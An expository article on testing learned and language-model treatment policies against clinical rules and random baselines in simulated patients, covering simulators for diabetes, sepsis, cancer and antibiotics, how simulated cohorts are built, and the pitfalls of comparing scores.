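# Testing AI treatment policies against clinical protocols in simulated patients

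## What is compared, and why in simulation

A treatment policy is a rule for choosing a treatment based on what a clinician or program knows about the patient. Some policies are written down, such as a hospital's insulin protocol. Others are learned by AI systems, which researchers have trained to dose insulin, manage sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) and choose among drugs for chronic illnesses. Researchers can test these systems without putting anyone at risk by having them treat simulated patients. A simulator is a program that computes how a simulated patient's state changes after each treatment. It can run any policy, so researchers can compare the AI system with a policy that picks treatments at random and with the rules that clinicians follow.

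Hargrave, Spaeth and Grosenick, in *EpiCare* (2024), ran this comparison on invented diseases. Each disease has sixteen hidden states, sixteen available treatments and eight measurable symptoms. A simulated patient gets up to eight courses of treatment, and care ends early at remission or at a serious adverse event. They tested three kinds of policy on eight such diseases. The first chose treatments at random. The second followed a rule meant to imitate a careful clinician. It began with the treatment that does best on average, revised its estimate after seeing how the patient responded, and avoided anything that would worsen a symptom already severe. The third was the best of seven learned policies, each trained on 131,072 simulated trial patients per disease. On a scale where 100 is the best possible result for a patient, random choice averaged −0.1, the clinician's rule 39.3 and the learned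 policy 78.0. Random choice brought 47% of patients into remission, the rule 72% and the learned policy 95%. Invented diseases have no real guidelines, so Hargrave and colleagues wrote the clinician's rule themselves, as an idealisation.

### Treatment as a sequence of decisions

A policy makes many choices for one patient, and each choice changes the situation in which it makes the next. This process is usually described in steps. At step t the patient is in a state s_t, which includes everything about the patient that affects how the illness will progress. The policy receives an observation o_t, such as a list of symptoms or a glucose reading, and picks an action a_t from the available treatments. The simulator then draws the patient's next state, with probabilities that depend on s_t and a_t, and gives a reward r_t, a number that scores the step. An episode follows one simulated patient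 from the start of treatment to an end point, and its return is the sum of its rewards.

EpiCare awards 100 points for remission and subtracts 100 for a serious adverse event. Every other step subtracts a few points, partly for the treatment and partly for the symptoms that remain. Suppose each failed course subtracts 8 points. A patient who recovers on the third course then has a return of 100 − 8 − 8 = 84, and a patient who goes through eight failed courses ends at −64. Choosing treatments at random cures slightly fewer than half of patients, and its average return is near zero because the gains from cured patients roughly cancel the losses from the rest.

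The value of a policy π is the return it would earn on average, over all the patients and chance events that the simulator can produce:

J(π) = E[r₀ + r₁ + … + r_T]

Here T is the last step of the episode and E is the average. Researchers usually estimate J by running the policy on many simulated patients and taking the mean return. Some also multiply later rewards by a discount factor slightly below one, so that early benefit counts for more.

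A policy's average return can hide harms. In the sepsis simulator of *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* (2026), episodes last at most twenty steps. A patient who goes home earns +1 and a patient who dies earns −1, so a policy's value is the probability of discharge minus the probability of death. A policy that sends 75% of patients home and loses 25% has a value of 0.5. So does a policy that sends half of them home, loses none and leaves the other half in hospital when the episode ends, though few clinicians would call the two equal. *MedGym* (2026), a benchmark whose simulator is fitted to intensive-care records, contains a less artificial case. The policy with the best average organ-failure score (4.95, where lower is better) kept blood lactate, a warning sign in sepsis, under the safety limit in 86% of time steps. A policy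 trained with an added safety constraint scored worse, at 5.92, but kept lactate under the limit in 93% of time steps. Careful comparisons therefore report harms separately from the return.

The policy usually sees only part of the patient's state. In EpiCare the sixteen disease states produce overlapping symptoms, so two patients who look alike may need different drugs. In the sepsis simulator the policy sees coarse readings of heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen and glucose, and which treatments are running, but not the patient's diabetes status, which changes how the illness develops. Such a problem is called a partially observable Markov decision process. A good policy therefore has to use the patient's history, since a drug that failed last week is evidence about the hidden state. Hargrave and colleagues ran a policy that could read the hidden state directly, and it averaged 95.2, well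 above the best policy that had to infer it.

Reinforcement learning is the family of machine-learning methods that derive a policy from rewards. The program may try actions in a simulator and shift towards those that lead to higher returns, or it may learn from a fixed set of recorded episodes, as the policies in EpiCare did. Either way, nobody writes the treatment rule by hand. The result is a policy in the sense above, but so is a simple rule. For example, *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Model and Measurement Uncertainty* (2026) uses as a comparator a rule that pauses a cancer drug once a disease measurement falls below half its starting level and resumes it when the measurement returns to its starting level.

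The policy under test can also be a language model. In *DiabAgent*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) connected Claude Opus 5.5 to a simulated insulin pump and glucose sensor. Once an hour, the model reviewed the readings and its own notes on the patient, then chose a dose or decided to wait. The sensor had errors and delays, and the model was not told about meals. Over 212 three-day tasks, the model averaged 73.5 on a 100-point index of glucose control, against 71.2 for OpenAPS, open-source software that adjusts insulin by fixed rules. The index is computed at the end from the whole glucose trace, not as a reward at each step, but the comparison is still of expected score per episode. The model's weights stayed fixed, with no reinforcement learning. Language models and reinforcement learning can also be combined. *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World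 Model* (2026) describes a language-model agent for sepsis that learned through repeated practice in a simulator, after general-purpose models with access to the same simulator had misread its forecasts.

### Why the test runs in a simulator

Hargrave and colleagues describe a chicken-and-egg problem. Nobody should deploy a treatment policy before evaluating its safety, but the direct way to evaluate it is to deploy it. Giving an untested policy control over patients' treatment is unethical, and *TECM* (2025), a study of heparin treatment in surgical sepsis, cites this constraint as a main reason AI treatment strategies are hard to evaluate.

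Hospital records hold thousands of real treatment sequences with known outcomes, but they show only what happened under the treatments clinicians chose. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, notes that the sickest patients receive different treatments and that the record captures the reasons incompletely. If doctors give a strong drug mostly to patients who are already failing, many patients who received it will have died, and a program trained on the records without accounting for this will learn to avoid the drug. The sepsis simulator deliberately reproduces this problem by hiding diabetes status, which affects both the recorded treatment and the patient's prospects. Records are also sparsest where a new policy differs most from current practice, which is where its developers most need to know what would happen.

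Off-policy evaluation estimates from past records how a policy would have performed, without running it. A common form gives extra weight to recorded episodes in which clinicians happened to act as the new policy would have, and averages their outcomes. Much of the field relies on off-policy evaluation, although its estimates were poor in EpiCare, where they could be checked against the true returns. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (2026) tabulates earlier studies of sepsis treatment and sedation, and lists many of them as "Retrospective evaluation only".

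In a simulator, researchers don't have to guess what an untried treatment would have done to a simulated patient, because they can run it. The policy chooses a treatment, the patient responds, and the response shapes the next decision. Researchers can also treat the same patient again under each policy, which no hospital can do. *ALPACA* (2026), a simulator of Alzheimer's disease, was used to run every policy on the same 1,000 generated starting patients, so no policy could look better because it drew healthier people. However, the results are only as good as the model of the patient, a limitation noted in *EHR-MPC* (2026), which tests sepsis policies both on records and in a simulator learned from records.

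### Three questions that a single result can seem to answer

When a learned policy scores 78 and a clinician's rule scores 39, a reader might conclude that the policy beats the rule in this simulator, that it would do so in another simulator, or that it would help patients. Each conclusion needs different evidence, and one can be true when the next is false.

Showing that a policy wins in a given simulator requires running both policies often enough and saying exactly which policy and which baseline ran. Even then, the win can depend on a large training set or a weak baseline. EpiCare's learned policies had 131,072 training patients per disease, while the largest real trial of the kind it imitates enrolled 2,876. When Hargrave and colleagues cut the training data, the first learned policy to overtake the clinician's rule needed 2,048 patients, and below 256 the same method did worse than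 random choice. Lee and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Antibiotic Stewardship in a Simulated Hospital Ward*, trained a policy to choose among three antibiotics for 200 simulated patients over 30 days. Across 50 episodes, the average share of resistant bacteria per patient at the end was 48.24%, against 62.63% under random prescribing, and the cure rate was 48.18% against 32.85%. The policy clearly beat random prescribing, but that is a weak baseline here because the simulator halves the strongest drug's killing power in mildly ill patients, and random prescribing gives them that drug about a third of the time. Lee and Liu also ran two simple rules based on severity, which did worse than the learned policies they were plotted against, but neither rule implements an actual guideline.

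Which policy scores higher can depend on the simulator. One of EpiCare's learned policies, trained with a method called TD3+BC, averaged 52.3 over the eight diseases, against 39.3 for the clinician's rule. On the third disease, it scored 10.6 and the rule scored 34.5. The same generator produced all eight diseases with the same settings, so switching between them is a mild change of simulator.

The result in the antibiotic ward may depend heavily on how strongly one drug acts on resistant bacteria. The learned policy lowered resistance while choosing the strongest drug 57% of the time, against 34% for random prescribing, which is the opposite of what antibiotic stewardship usually recommends. This could work because of the growth and kill rates in the ward's equations. When few bacteria are present, the resistant strain grows by 0.55 per day and the body's defences remove 0.10, a net growth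 of 0.45. The weakest drug removes 0.33 per day, the middle one 0.19 and the strongest 0.50, so only the strongest drug makes a resistant infection shrink. If its effect on resistant bacteria had been a fifth weaker, it would have removed 0.40, and resistant bacteria would have kept growing under every drug. Lee and Liu describe their parameters as heuristic starting points and did not fit them to any hospital. They tested the policy with the transmission and mutation rates moved up and down by 20%, and the resistant share stayed between about 46% and 50%. They did not vary the drug strengths or rerun the random policy, so the test doesn't establish whether the advantage would hold in a ward with different drugs.

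Running more simulated episodes does not help establish whether patients would benefit. Hargrave and colleagues warn against treating EpiCare as a model of any particular disease. *Medical world models in healthcare* (2026) argues that even a simulator that tracks one disease well needs validation for the specific question it is used to answer. The reward may also be the wrong target. Zhao gives the example of length of stay, which seems sensible to reduce, but a policy may learn to do so by discharging people too early. In a hospital, the policy would also rarely act alone. Clinicians would accept some of its recommendations, change or delay others and ignore the rest, so patients' treatment would combine the policy's decisions with the clinicians', which these simulators do not model.

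## How simulated patients are made

Every simulator needs a rule for how a patient changes from one moment to the next. Most of the rules in use share one outline:

s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t; θ) + w_t

A simulator uses a function f to compute the patient's next state from the current state s_t, the treatment a_t, the patient's parameters θ and a random disturbance w_t, which is new at every step. The parameters θ are values specific to each patient, such as body weight or insulin sensitivity. Developers can base f on physiology, fit it to hospital records, write it by hand or leave it to a language model. Their choice affects every later comparison, because a policy's score can reflect only the effects that f includes.

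### Physiological equations

Type 1 diabetes has the most developed simulators. People with this disease make almost no insulin, the hormone that moves glucose from the blood into the tissues and limits how much the liver releases, so they need to take it by pump or injection. Researchers at the universities of Virginia and Padova modeled this process in the UVA/Padova simulator, which the US Food and Drug Administration accepts in place of some preclinical trials. *Towards the Integration of an Islet-Based Biosensor in Closed-Loop Therapies* (Olçomendy, Cassany and colleagues, 2022) describes version 3.2 as a system of 18 quantities, five of which track glucagon, a hormone that raises blood glucose.

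An open-source version of the model is one of four treatment simulators that Luo, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *DTR-Bench*, assembled for testing learned policies. Two of its equations track glucose:

dG_p/dt = EGP + Ra − U_ii − E − k₁G_p + k₂G_t

dG_t/dt = −U_id + k₁G_p − k₂G_t

G_p is the glucose in the blood and G_t is the glucose in the tissues. Glucose enters the blood from the liver (EGP) and from digested food (Ra). It leaves through uptake that needs no insulin, mainly by the brain (U_ii), and through the urine when levels are high (E). The terms with k₁ and k₂ describe glucose moving between the blood and tissues, and insulin-dependent uptake (U_id) removes it from the tissues.

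Insulin raises U_id and lowers the liver's output:

EGP = k_p1 − k_p2·G_p − k_p3·X_L

X_L, the insulin signal in the liver, lags behind the insulin in the blood because the model passes the signal through two delay equations in a row. This delay is a major reason dosing is hard. If a policy keeps adding insulin while glucose is still high, several doses will later act at the same time, and glucose may fall too far.

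A meal passes through the stomach, first as a solid and then as a liquid, and enters the gut, which releases glucose at the rate Ra = f·k_abs·Q_gut/BW. Q_gut is the glucose in the gut, k_abs is the speed of absorption, f (here a single number) is the fraction that reaches the blood, and BW is body weight. Because the formula divides by body weight, the same meal adds glucose 2.5 times as fast, per kilogram, in a 30 kg child as in a 75 kg adult whose other parameters are the same.

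The program computes the rate of change of every amount from the current amounts, adds each rate times a short time step to its amount, and repeats. In the DTR-Bench version, the policy sets the pump every five minutes.

*Evaluation of blood glucose level control in type 1 diabetic patients* lists three parts of the simulator besides the patient: a sensor with measurement error, a controller that sets the dose, and a pump that delivers insulin in discrete amounts under the skin. The policy under test replaces the controller. It receives the sensor's reading instead of the true blood glucose, and its doses take time to reach the blood. *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* (2026) used models of two commercial devices, the GuardianRT sensor and the Insulet pump, in a simulator that can reproduce faults such as sensor drift and infusion delay.

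According to *A statistical virtual patient population for the glucoregulatory system*, the 2008 version of the model underestimated hypoglycaemia, or dangerously low glucose. In 2013 the developers changed how insulin acts below a glucose threshold and added glucagon, which the body releases to counter a fall in glucose. A dosing policy that caused too many lows probably looked safer in the 2008 version than it would have in the 2013 one. Olçomendy and colleagues note that version 3.2 has no daily rhythm in insulin sensitivity, which limits what a simulation of several meals can show. The simulator also lacks physical activity, as *A metamodel-based flexible insulin therapy for type 1 diabetes patients* notes, so it can't show whether a policy copes well with exercise. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes*, review the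 2017 version and still list its rigid treatment of exercise and limited handling of fat and protein as weaknesses.

Other groups have written their own equations. *Development platform for artificial pancreas algorithms* uses thirteen equations in seven subsystems and lets developers add their own patient models. In 2019, Resalat and colleagues used data from 20 real patients to generate a virtual population whose glucose responds to exercise. They checked it by building virtual twins of those 20 patients and comparing the time each twin and the matching patient spent in the target glucose range, which is a weaker test than predicting results for new patients.

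### Dynamics learned from hospital records

For sepsis in intensive care, nobody has equations as well developed as those for glucose. The developers of *MedGym* therefore fitted their simulator to MIMIC-III, an open database of more than 40,000 intensive-care admissions. They took 770 patients with sepsis and built a separate model for each. The state has six variables: two measures of blood oxygen, bilirubin (a marker of liver function), a consciousness score, urine output and lactate. The treatment has three controls: inspired oxygen, intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The transition is

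x_{t+δt} = F_ξ(x_t, u_t, δt) + W,  W ~ N(0, δt·σ²I)

Here x is the state, u the treatment, δt the time until the next decision and ξ a label for the patient. F gives the expected change. W is random noise, drawn separately for each variable from a bell curve centred on zero. Its variance grows in proportion to the elapsed time, so the random spread after four hours is twice that after one hour. MedGym allows δt to vary, whereas benchmarks such as EpiCare and ICU-Sepsis, a simulator built from intensive-care records, use fixed time steps.

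F combines simple physiological equations with a neural network that corrects them. The equation for lactate, for example, is

dLac/dt = k₇·Vaso + k₈·h(SpO₂) − k₉·[Lac]⁺ − k₁₀·Fluid

where h grows as blood oxygen falls below normal and [Lac]⁺ is the amount by which lactate exceeds the patient's average. Vasopressors push lactate up and fluids push it down, so the equation already favours some treatments before the network sees any data. The equation for consciousness contains only terms that lower it, and any recovery has to come from the neural correction. The developers describe the equations as a rough guide to the direction of effects.

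The records probably shape the simulator more than the equations do. During fitting, the term that ties the model to the equations has a weight that falls from 0.1 to 0.02, while the three terms for matching and smoothing the record have weights between 5 and 40. Each patient's model has about 50,000 adjustable parameters, but even with hourly readings, a 130-hour stay yields fewer than 800 values of the six variables. A model this flexible can reproduce a record closely without having learned how the patient responds to treatment.

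The developers compared three models' predictions for one patient over such a stay. The patient's own model had a normalised error of 0.314, compared with 0.784 for a model built from similar patients and 0.846 for one built from the whole training population. On the usual definition, always predicting the average gives an error of 1, so the population model was only slightly better than that. The patient's own model had an advantage because it had been fitted to the whole stay. When the developers refitted it on the first 70% of the record, it still followed the main trends in the remaining 30%.

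Even if the network predicts the recorded data accurately, it may be wrong about treatments that the patient never received. If doctors always raised the vasopressor dose when a patient worsened, the data don't show what happens when the dose is held steady, but a learned policy may hold it steady. MedGym's developers acknowledge that more observational data can't solve this problem, and they present the simulator as a way to compare algorithms, not as a validated predictor of treatment effects.

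The policy's task is easier than a clinician's because the policy receives the full state and the developers switched off the simulator's measurement noise in every experiment. They also filled gaps in the records by carrying the last value forward, which leaves bilirubin nearly constant through many stays.

### Dynamics written by hand

A builder can also invent the rule for how patients change. Qin, Yu and Wang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning enhanced Online Adaptive Clinical Decision Support*, tested a treatment recommender on invented patients with ten features, including blood pressure, heart rate, glucose, oxygen saturation and age, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Starting values come from bell curves with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.15 for blood pressure, 0.1 for heart rate and 0.2 for glucose. The five treatments are three drugs, a combination and a placebo.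 At each step the program adds the treatment's basic effect, some interaction effects and a little noise to the features, then limits each result to between 0 and 1. The reward penalises distance from 0.5, adds a bonus when key readings move towards it, and subtracts a penalty for the treatment. An episode ends if oxygen saturation falls very low. Qin and colleagues generated 10,000 patient histories of up to 50 steps.

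The average patient in this cohort starts with ideal blood pressure, heart rate and glucose. Leaving patients untreated might therefore do fairly well, but Qin and colleagues compared their policy only with other learned policies. Their policy averaged 37.73, against 36.70 for DQN, a standard method.

They also scored the policies in a learned copy of the hand-written simulator, not in the simulator itself. The copy is a neural network whose output can change a feature by at most 0.05 per step:

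s_{t+1} = clip(s_t + 0.05·tanh(f(history)), 0, 1)

The function tanh always lies between −1 and 1, and "clip" cuts off values outside the range. A patient whose glucose is at 0.9 therefore needs at least eight steps to reach 0.5, whatever the treatment, and no patient can collapse suddenly. The copy's squared error grew about thirteenfold between the first and fifth predicted steps. A one-point lead is weak evidence even about the invented disease, because the standard deviation was about 11 for both methods.

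The sepsis simulator in DTR-Bench, which Oberst and Sontag devised, uses set probabilities to update a patient's vital signs. When a patient is on antibiotics, a high heart rate returns to normal with probability 0.5 at each step. Ventilation restores low oxygen with probability 0.7. Vasopressors raise low blood pressure to normal with probability 0.7 in a patient without diabetes. In a patient with diabetes, they raise it to normal with probability 0.5 and to high with probability 0.4. A patient dies when three or more vital signs are abnormal, and goes home when all are normal and every treatment has stopped. Luo and colleagues say that Oberst and Sontag chose the probabilities from experience.

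Hand-written rules are useful because the builder knows exactly how the simulated patients behave and can change them at will. In a second experiment, Qin and colleagues gave the recommender 1,000 treatment steps from the original cohort, then made the population older by adding 0.3 to the age feature of every new patient, a shift of about 22 years on a scale from 18 to 90. No hospital could supply such a controlled change. But success under invented rules shows only that a policy can learn rules of that kind.

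### Patients played by language models

A language model can simulate the patient or the hospital instead of choosing the treatment. In current benchmarks, the program under test usually reads a short case description, asks for examinations and then names a diagnosis. If the program asks for an examination the real patient never had, a language model writes a plausible result. Some benchmarks give instructions to a general-purpose model, which their builders call a gatekeeper. Others use a model trained on hospital records. Either model usually sees the full record, including the final diagnosis, so it could reveal the answer.

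Zhu, Li and Mao (2026), in *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, used records of 27,489 emergency admissions to test whether giving a simulator the patient's final diagnosis makes its simulated laboratory results more predictive of that diagnosis. They gave simulators the patient's history with the diagnosis, the history without it, or only the patient's sex and main complaint. They then trained a separate statistical model on real laboratory results to predict which of 50 diagnosis categories a patient belonged to, and applied it to the simulated results. Adding the diagnosis to the simulator's input raised the share of correct predictions by at most 1.4 percentage points.

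The gatekeepers instead produced results that carried less information than real ones. In eight categories that doctors usually establish through laboratory tests, the statistical model gave the true diagnosis a probability of 0.264 from real results and 0.110 from those of the largest gatekeeper tested on those categories. Chance would give 0.02, so the simulated results kept (0.110 − 0.02)/(0.264 − 0.02), or about 37%, of the signal. Across all categories, gatekeepers kept between 16% and 62%, depending on the gatekeeper and the statistical model, while a simulator trained on records kept more than 70%.

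Simulated patients were also too typical. Real patients often have a normal result where their disease usually produces an abnormal one. One gatekeeper changed 61% of these normal results to the abnormal textbook value when given the full history and diagnosis, and 39% when given only the complaint. A cohort like this has fewer atypical cases than a hospital does, and a treatment rule is most likely to fail on those cases.

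The main leak was in the case description, which benchmark builders often write from the discharge summary, a document the doctor composes after the diagnosis is known. Four language models named the right diagnosis in 25.4% of cases when they read only what was on record at arrival, 39.7% when they read a benchmark-style summary, and 45.3% when they read the history in the discharge summary. Deleting the names of diagnoses did not change the gap, because other words, such as "melena" (black stools) for a bleeding gut, still indicated the diagnosis. Zhu and colleagues repeated the comparison on patients they had held back and found gaps of 11.1 and 18.1 percentage points. They call the gap an upper bound on the effect of hindsight, because a doctor at the bedside would also have heard the patient's own account, which the database lacks.

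The audit covers diagnosis and laboratory results, not responses to treatment, so it doesn't show whether a language model can simulate a patient who gets better or worse on a drug. However, the leak in the case description would also affect a treatment test. Between 42% and 47% of the histories mentioned a procedure that doctors had already performed, which would give a policy hints about the treatment it is supposed to choose.

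### Drawing a cohort

The equations describe a kind of patient, so building a cohort requires many values of θ. Because parameters are correlated in real people, the UVA/Padova model doesn't use a separate distribution for each one. It uses a joint distribution, which gives the probability of whole combinations. The 2008 version has 100 virtual adults generated around a nominal insulin sensitivity, 100 children with higher sensitivity, and 100 adolescents with lower sensitivity.

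A random draw can produce a patient who could not exist, so a careful builder screens the draws before using them. For example, the builder can use the glucose equations to check whether the liver produces less glucose than the body consumes when glucose is normal and there is no insulin. If it does, the patient's glucose will fall when insulin stops, which doesn't happen in type 1 diabetes, so the builder should discard the draw. But if the builder also discards patients whose glucose swings widely, the cohort loses the people who are hardest to treat, and every policy will look safer.

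Simulated patients differ from one another in their parameters, and the disturbance w_t adds variation within each patient. The DTR-Bench results for diabetes separate these two sources of variation. In the original setting, which had one patient and no chance events, the best of three untrained baselines (random doses, no drug and the maximum dose) averaged −187.86 over 25,000 test episodes, with a standard deviation of zero because every run was the same. When Luo and colleagues added only differences among patients, the best baseline averaged −182.86 with a standard deviation of 45.51.

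Simulators differ in which kind of variation they contain. MedGym has both, through ξ and W. In Qin and colleagues' cohort, every patient follows the same transition rule, so two patients with identical readings respond alike apart from noise. In version 3.2 of the UVA/Padova simulator, a patient responds to insulin the same way in the morning and at night, so a policy that has found the right dose for one day can repeat it the next. The later model adds variation over the day. According to *In Silico Head-to-Head Comparison of Insulin Glargine 300 U/mL and Insulin Degludec*, this extended the simulator's valid use from single meals to several.

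Building a simulated cohort also involves choosing the patients' meals. Olçomendy and colleagues argue that one fixed menu overfeeds some virtual patients and underfeeds others, so they scaled each meal to body weight while keeping the average daily intake the same.

Many studies use a small cohort. *Efficient Closed Loop Simulation of Do-It-Yourself Artificial Pancreas Systems* (Schmitzer, Strobel and colleagues, 2021) uses the standard set of 10 adults, 10 adolescents and 10 children. Olçomendy and colleagues count 33 patients because the package adds an average patient for each age group. The full population has 300 patients, 100 in each group.

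Ten patients are too few to reveal uncommon harms. If a policy causes dangerously low blood sugar in 5% of adults, a random sample of ten adults has about a 60% chance of including none of them (0.95¹⁰), while a sample of a hundred has less than a 1% chance. Running more episodes on the same patients doesn't help. If the 5,000 test episodes of one DTR-Bench run are spread evenly over 30 patients, each patient appears about 167 times, but the policy is still tested on only 30 different physiologies.

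The make-up of the cohort can matter as much as its size. Schmitzer and colleagues tested AndroidAPS, free software that adjusts an insulin pump automatically. The median time in range was 93.6% among the adults, 83.2% among the adolescents and 73.8% among the children. A study that used only the adults would have reported a median about 20 points higher than one that used only the children. The median over all 30 patients was 82.5%, whereas Toffanin and colleagues had reported 92.6% for the same algorithm and meal plan. Schmitzer and colleagues used a different virtual population and could not match every setting, so the ten-point difference can't be attributed to the patients alone. Comparing results across papers is still risky, even when the software and the simulator have the same names. The 2026 study with the GuardianRT sensor tested 10 adults and 10 children but no adolescents, the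 group to which the 2008 builders gave the lowest insulin sensitivity.

### Adding patient variation, noise and missing values

DTR-Bench was an early attempt to measure how much choices in simulator design matter. Its four simulators cover chemotherapy, chemotherapy combined with radiotherapy, sepsis and type 1 diabetes. Luo and colleagues tuned twelve learning methods, trained each with five seeds and tested every trained policy on 5,000 episodes. They did this first with the original simulators, then let the patients' parameters vary, added noise to the readings, and finally hid some of the readings.

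The table gives average returns for one method, Double DQN, which learns to estimate the long-run score of each available treatment. The scales differ between simulators, so only comparisons within a simulator make sense.

| Simulator | Policy | Original | Patients vary | Noise added | Readings missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemotherapy | Double DQN | 370.6 | 170.0 | 134.4 | 132.0 |
| Chemotherapy | Best untrained baseline | 62.3 | 64.1 | 60.6 | 60.6 |
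| Chemotherapy and radiotherapy | Double DQN | 86.9 | 132.8 | 126.4 | 115.3 |
| Chemotherapy and radiotherapy | Best untrained baseline | −90.8 | −90.8 | −90.8 | −90.8 |
| Sepsis | Double DQN | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.09 | −0.12 |
| Sepsis | Best untrained baseline | −0.81 | −0.82 | −0.82 | −0.82 |
| Type 1 diabetes | Double DQN | 105.3 | −151.9 | −156.9 | −152.6 |
| Type 1 diabetes | Best untrained baseline | −187.9 | −182.9 | −184.4 | −184.4 |

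The results changed most for diabetes. With one patient, most of the methods earned positive returns, and the best, SAC, averaged 170.6. When the patients varied, all twelve averages were negative, and four were below the untrained baseline. Luo and colleagues attribute the drop to the differences between children, adolescents and adults. A policy that does well on a single patient may have learned only the doses that suit that patient, and testing it on that patient alone can't show whether it has learned how to dose others.

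In chemotherapy, Double DQN's average return fell by more than half when patients varied, and its standard deviation rose from 18 to 375. Adding noise and missing readings after that did less damage. In sepsis, missing readings did the most harm, pushing the average return below zero, which means deaths outweighed discharges.

In the combined cancer treatment, eight of the twelve methods scored higher with varied patients than with the original ones, and one of them, TD3, improved at every stage. This doesn't fit the consistent decline that Luo and colleagues describe across the benchmark. Varied training patients can help a method explore, but scores differed so much between runs that some of these gains may be due to chance.

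Adding a memory of past readings to Double DQN lowered its average with varied patients in all four simulators. Memory makes a policy harder to train, and here its benefits evidently did not make up for that. The untrained baselines are also easy to beat, since none of them follows a clinical rule.

### Timing and personalisation

MedGym lets the experimenter vary how often a policy acts and how closely its training patients resemble the one it treats. A policy with fixed timing updates the treatment at regular intervals, while one with adaptive timing chooses both the treatment and how long to keep it. The developers trained policies for a single patient, for a cluster of similar patients and for the whole training population, and tested them on 70 patients whose records they had left out of the cluster and population models.

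Policies did better when their training patients were more similar to the test patient. With fixed timing, the average organ-failure score over the stay (lower is better) was 7.96 for the population policies, 7.23 for the cluster policies and 6.41 for the individual policies. The individual policies had an unfair advantage because they were trained and tested on the same simulated patient. The developers treat the individual policies' score as a limit on what personalisation could achieve. The cluster policies also use information a doctor lacks at admission, because the developers chose each patient's cluster from the whole record.

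Adaptive timing lowered the average score over the stay at all three levels, with the largest drop for the population policies, from 7.96 to 7.45. But at 96 hours, individual policies scored 5.63 with fixed timing and 5.87 with adaptive timing, so which schedule is better for them depends on whether one scores the whole stay or its end. These gaps are small compared with the variation among patients (standard deviation 1.5 to 2.1), and each policy was trained with only one seed.

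The developers repeated the test for acute hypotension, or dangerously low blood pressure, with ten test patients from an artificial dataset modelled on MIMIC-III. Adaptive timing raised the share of time with adequate blood pressure from 77.8% to 96.3% for individual policies but lowered it from 76.6% to 61.8% for cluster policies. Although the disease and learning method were the same, whether adaptive timing appeared to help depended on the type of policy tested.

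When policies had to learn from a fixed set of recorded episodes, grouping similar patients brought most of the benefit of personalisation with DQN, but almost none with a more cautious method that avoids treatments that are rare in the records. With DQN, cluster training gave almost the same organ-failure score over the stay as individual training (7.84 against 7.88), and both were well below the population policy's 9.20. With the cautious method, the cluster policies ended at 7.00 and the population policies at 7.06, while the individual policies reached 5.82.

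## Random policies and the best achievable result

A return from a simulator means little without something to compare it with. To judge a learned policy that keeps 86% of simulated sepsis patients alive, readers need to know how many would have lived under careless treatment and how many the best possible treatment could have saved.

The first baseline is a random policy, which picks each of the M available treatments with probability 1/M at every step, whatever the patient's condition. Its return shows how much of a score comes from the patients and the simulator's rules rather than from skill in choosing treatments. In EpiCare, random choice brought almost half of the patients into remission, so a policy with a 50% remission rate there would have learned next to nothing.

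The random policy also helps find mistakes. Doctors in intensive care should do better than random dosing. If they don't, the simulated treatments may have little effect, the simulator's builder may have filled gaps in the data in a way that favors careless policies, or the scoring method may be wrong. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, recommend naive baselines both as a lower reference and as a check on the evaluation, and note that many studies of learned treatment policies leave them out.

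### Never treat, always treat, alternate

Luo and colleagues worked with 25 treatments for sepsis, the combinations of five dose levels of intravenous fluid and five of vasopressors. Besides the random policy, they defined four others that ignore the patient's condition. One always gives no drugs, and one always gives the maximum dose of both. The "alternating" policy gives nothing or the maximum dose of both with equal probability. The last draws from the 25 treatments in proportion to how often clinicians used each overall.

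Each of these baselines can reveal a different fault. The no-drug policy shows the natural course of the simulated disease. If a learned policy scores no higher, the patients recover by themselves or the treatments do nothing. Qin and colleagues, whose average simulated patient starts with ideal readings, could have checked for this by running the no-drug policy. If the maximum-dose policy scores highest, the simulator probably lacks side effects, and a learned policy will exploit that. The frequency-weighted policy picks treatments by how common they are, regardless of the patient, so a learned policy that only matches its score has not learned to fit treatments to patients.

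Evaluations on past records can use the same baselines. *Learning from the Unseen* (2026) used 500 intensive-care stays to estimate organ-failure scores (lower is better) for a policy that always gives intravenous treatment and one that never does. Under one estimator, the scores were 66.29 and 67.15, and their confidence intervals overlapped almost entirely. Under the paper's proposed estimator, they were 62.10 and 68.63, with intervals well apart. A third policy, which gave treatment only when the current organ-failure score was at least 3, scored 65.92 under the proposed estimator, worse than treating everyone. Since only the proposed estimator shows a clear difference between always and never treating, a small difference between two more complex policies on the same records would deserve little trust.

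### Computing the best achievable result

Some simulators are tables. For every state and treatment, the table lists the probability p(s′ | s, a) of each possible next state. Because the table is complete, a computer can find the best policy exactly, without trial and error. The usual method is value iteration. It starts by giving every state a value of zero, then repeatedly applies the update

V(s) ← max over a of Σ p(s′ | s, a) · [R(s′) + V(s′)]

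R(s′) is the reward for entering the next state, and the sum runs over all possible next states. The update sets each state's value to the expected score of its best treatment, given the current estimates for the states that follow. When the values stop changing, the best policy picks the treatment with the highest expected score in each state.

Gross (2026) gives a small example in *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*. A patient in the first state can receive one of two treatments. The first leads to recovery with probability 0.3 and to a second state with probability 0.7. The other leads to the second state with probability 0.4 and to death with probability 0.6. The second state has only one treatment, which saves 80% of patients. If survival scores 1 and death 0, the first treatment has an expected score of 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.86, and the other has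 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. The best policy therefore saves 86% of patients, the worst saves 32%, and choosing between the two treatments by coin toss saves 59%.

Many simulators are not tabular, or hide part of the patient's state from the policy. Their developers can still set an upper reference by running a policy that sees the hidden state, as Hargrave and colleagues did in EpiCare. Even the best policy that sees only symptoms may not match this reference, so falling short of it does not prove that a policy learned badly.

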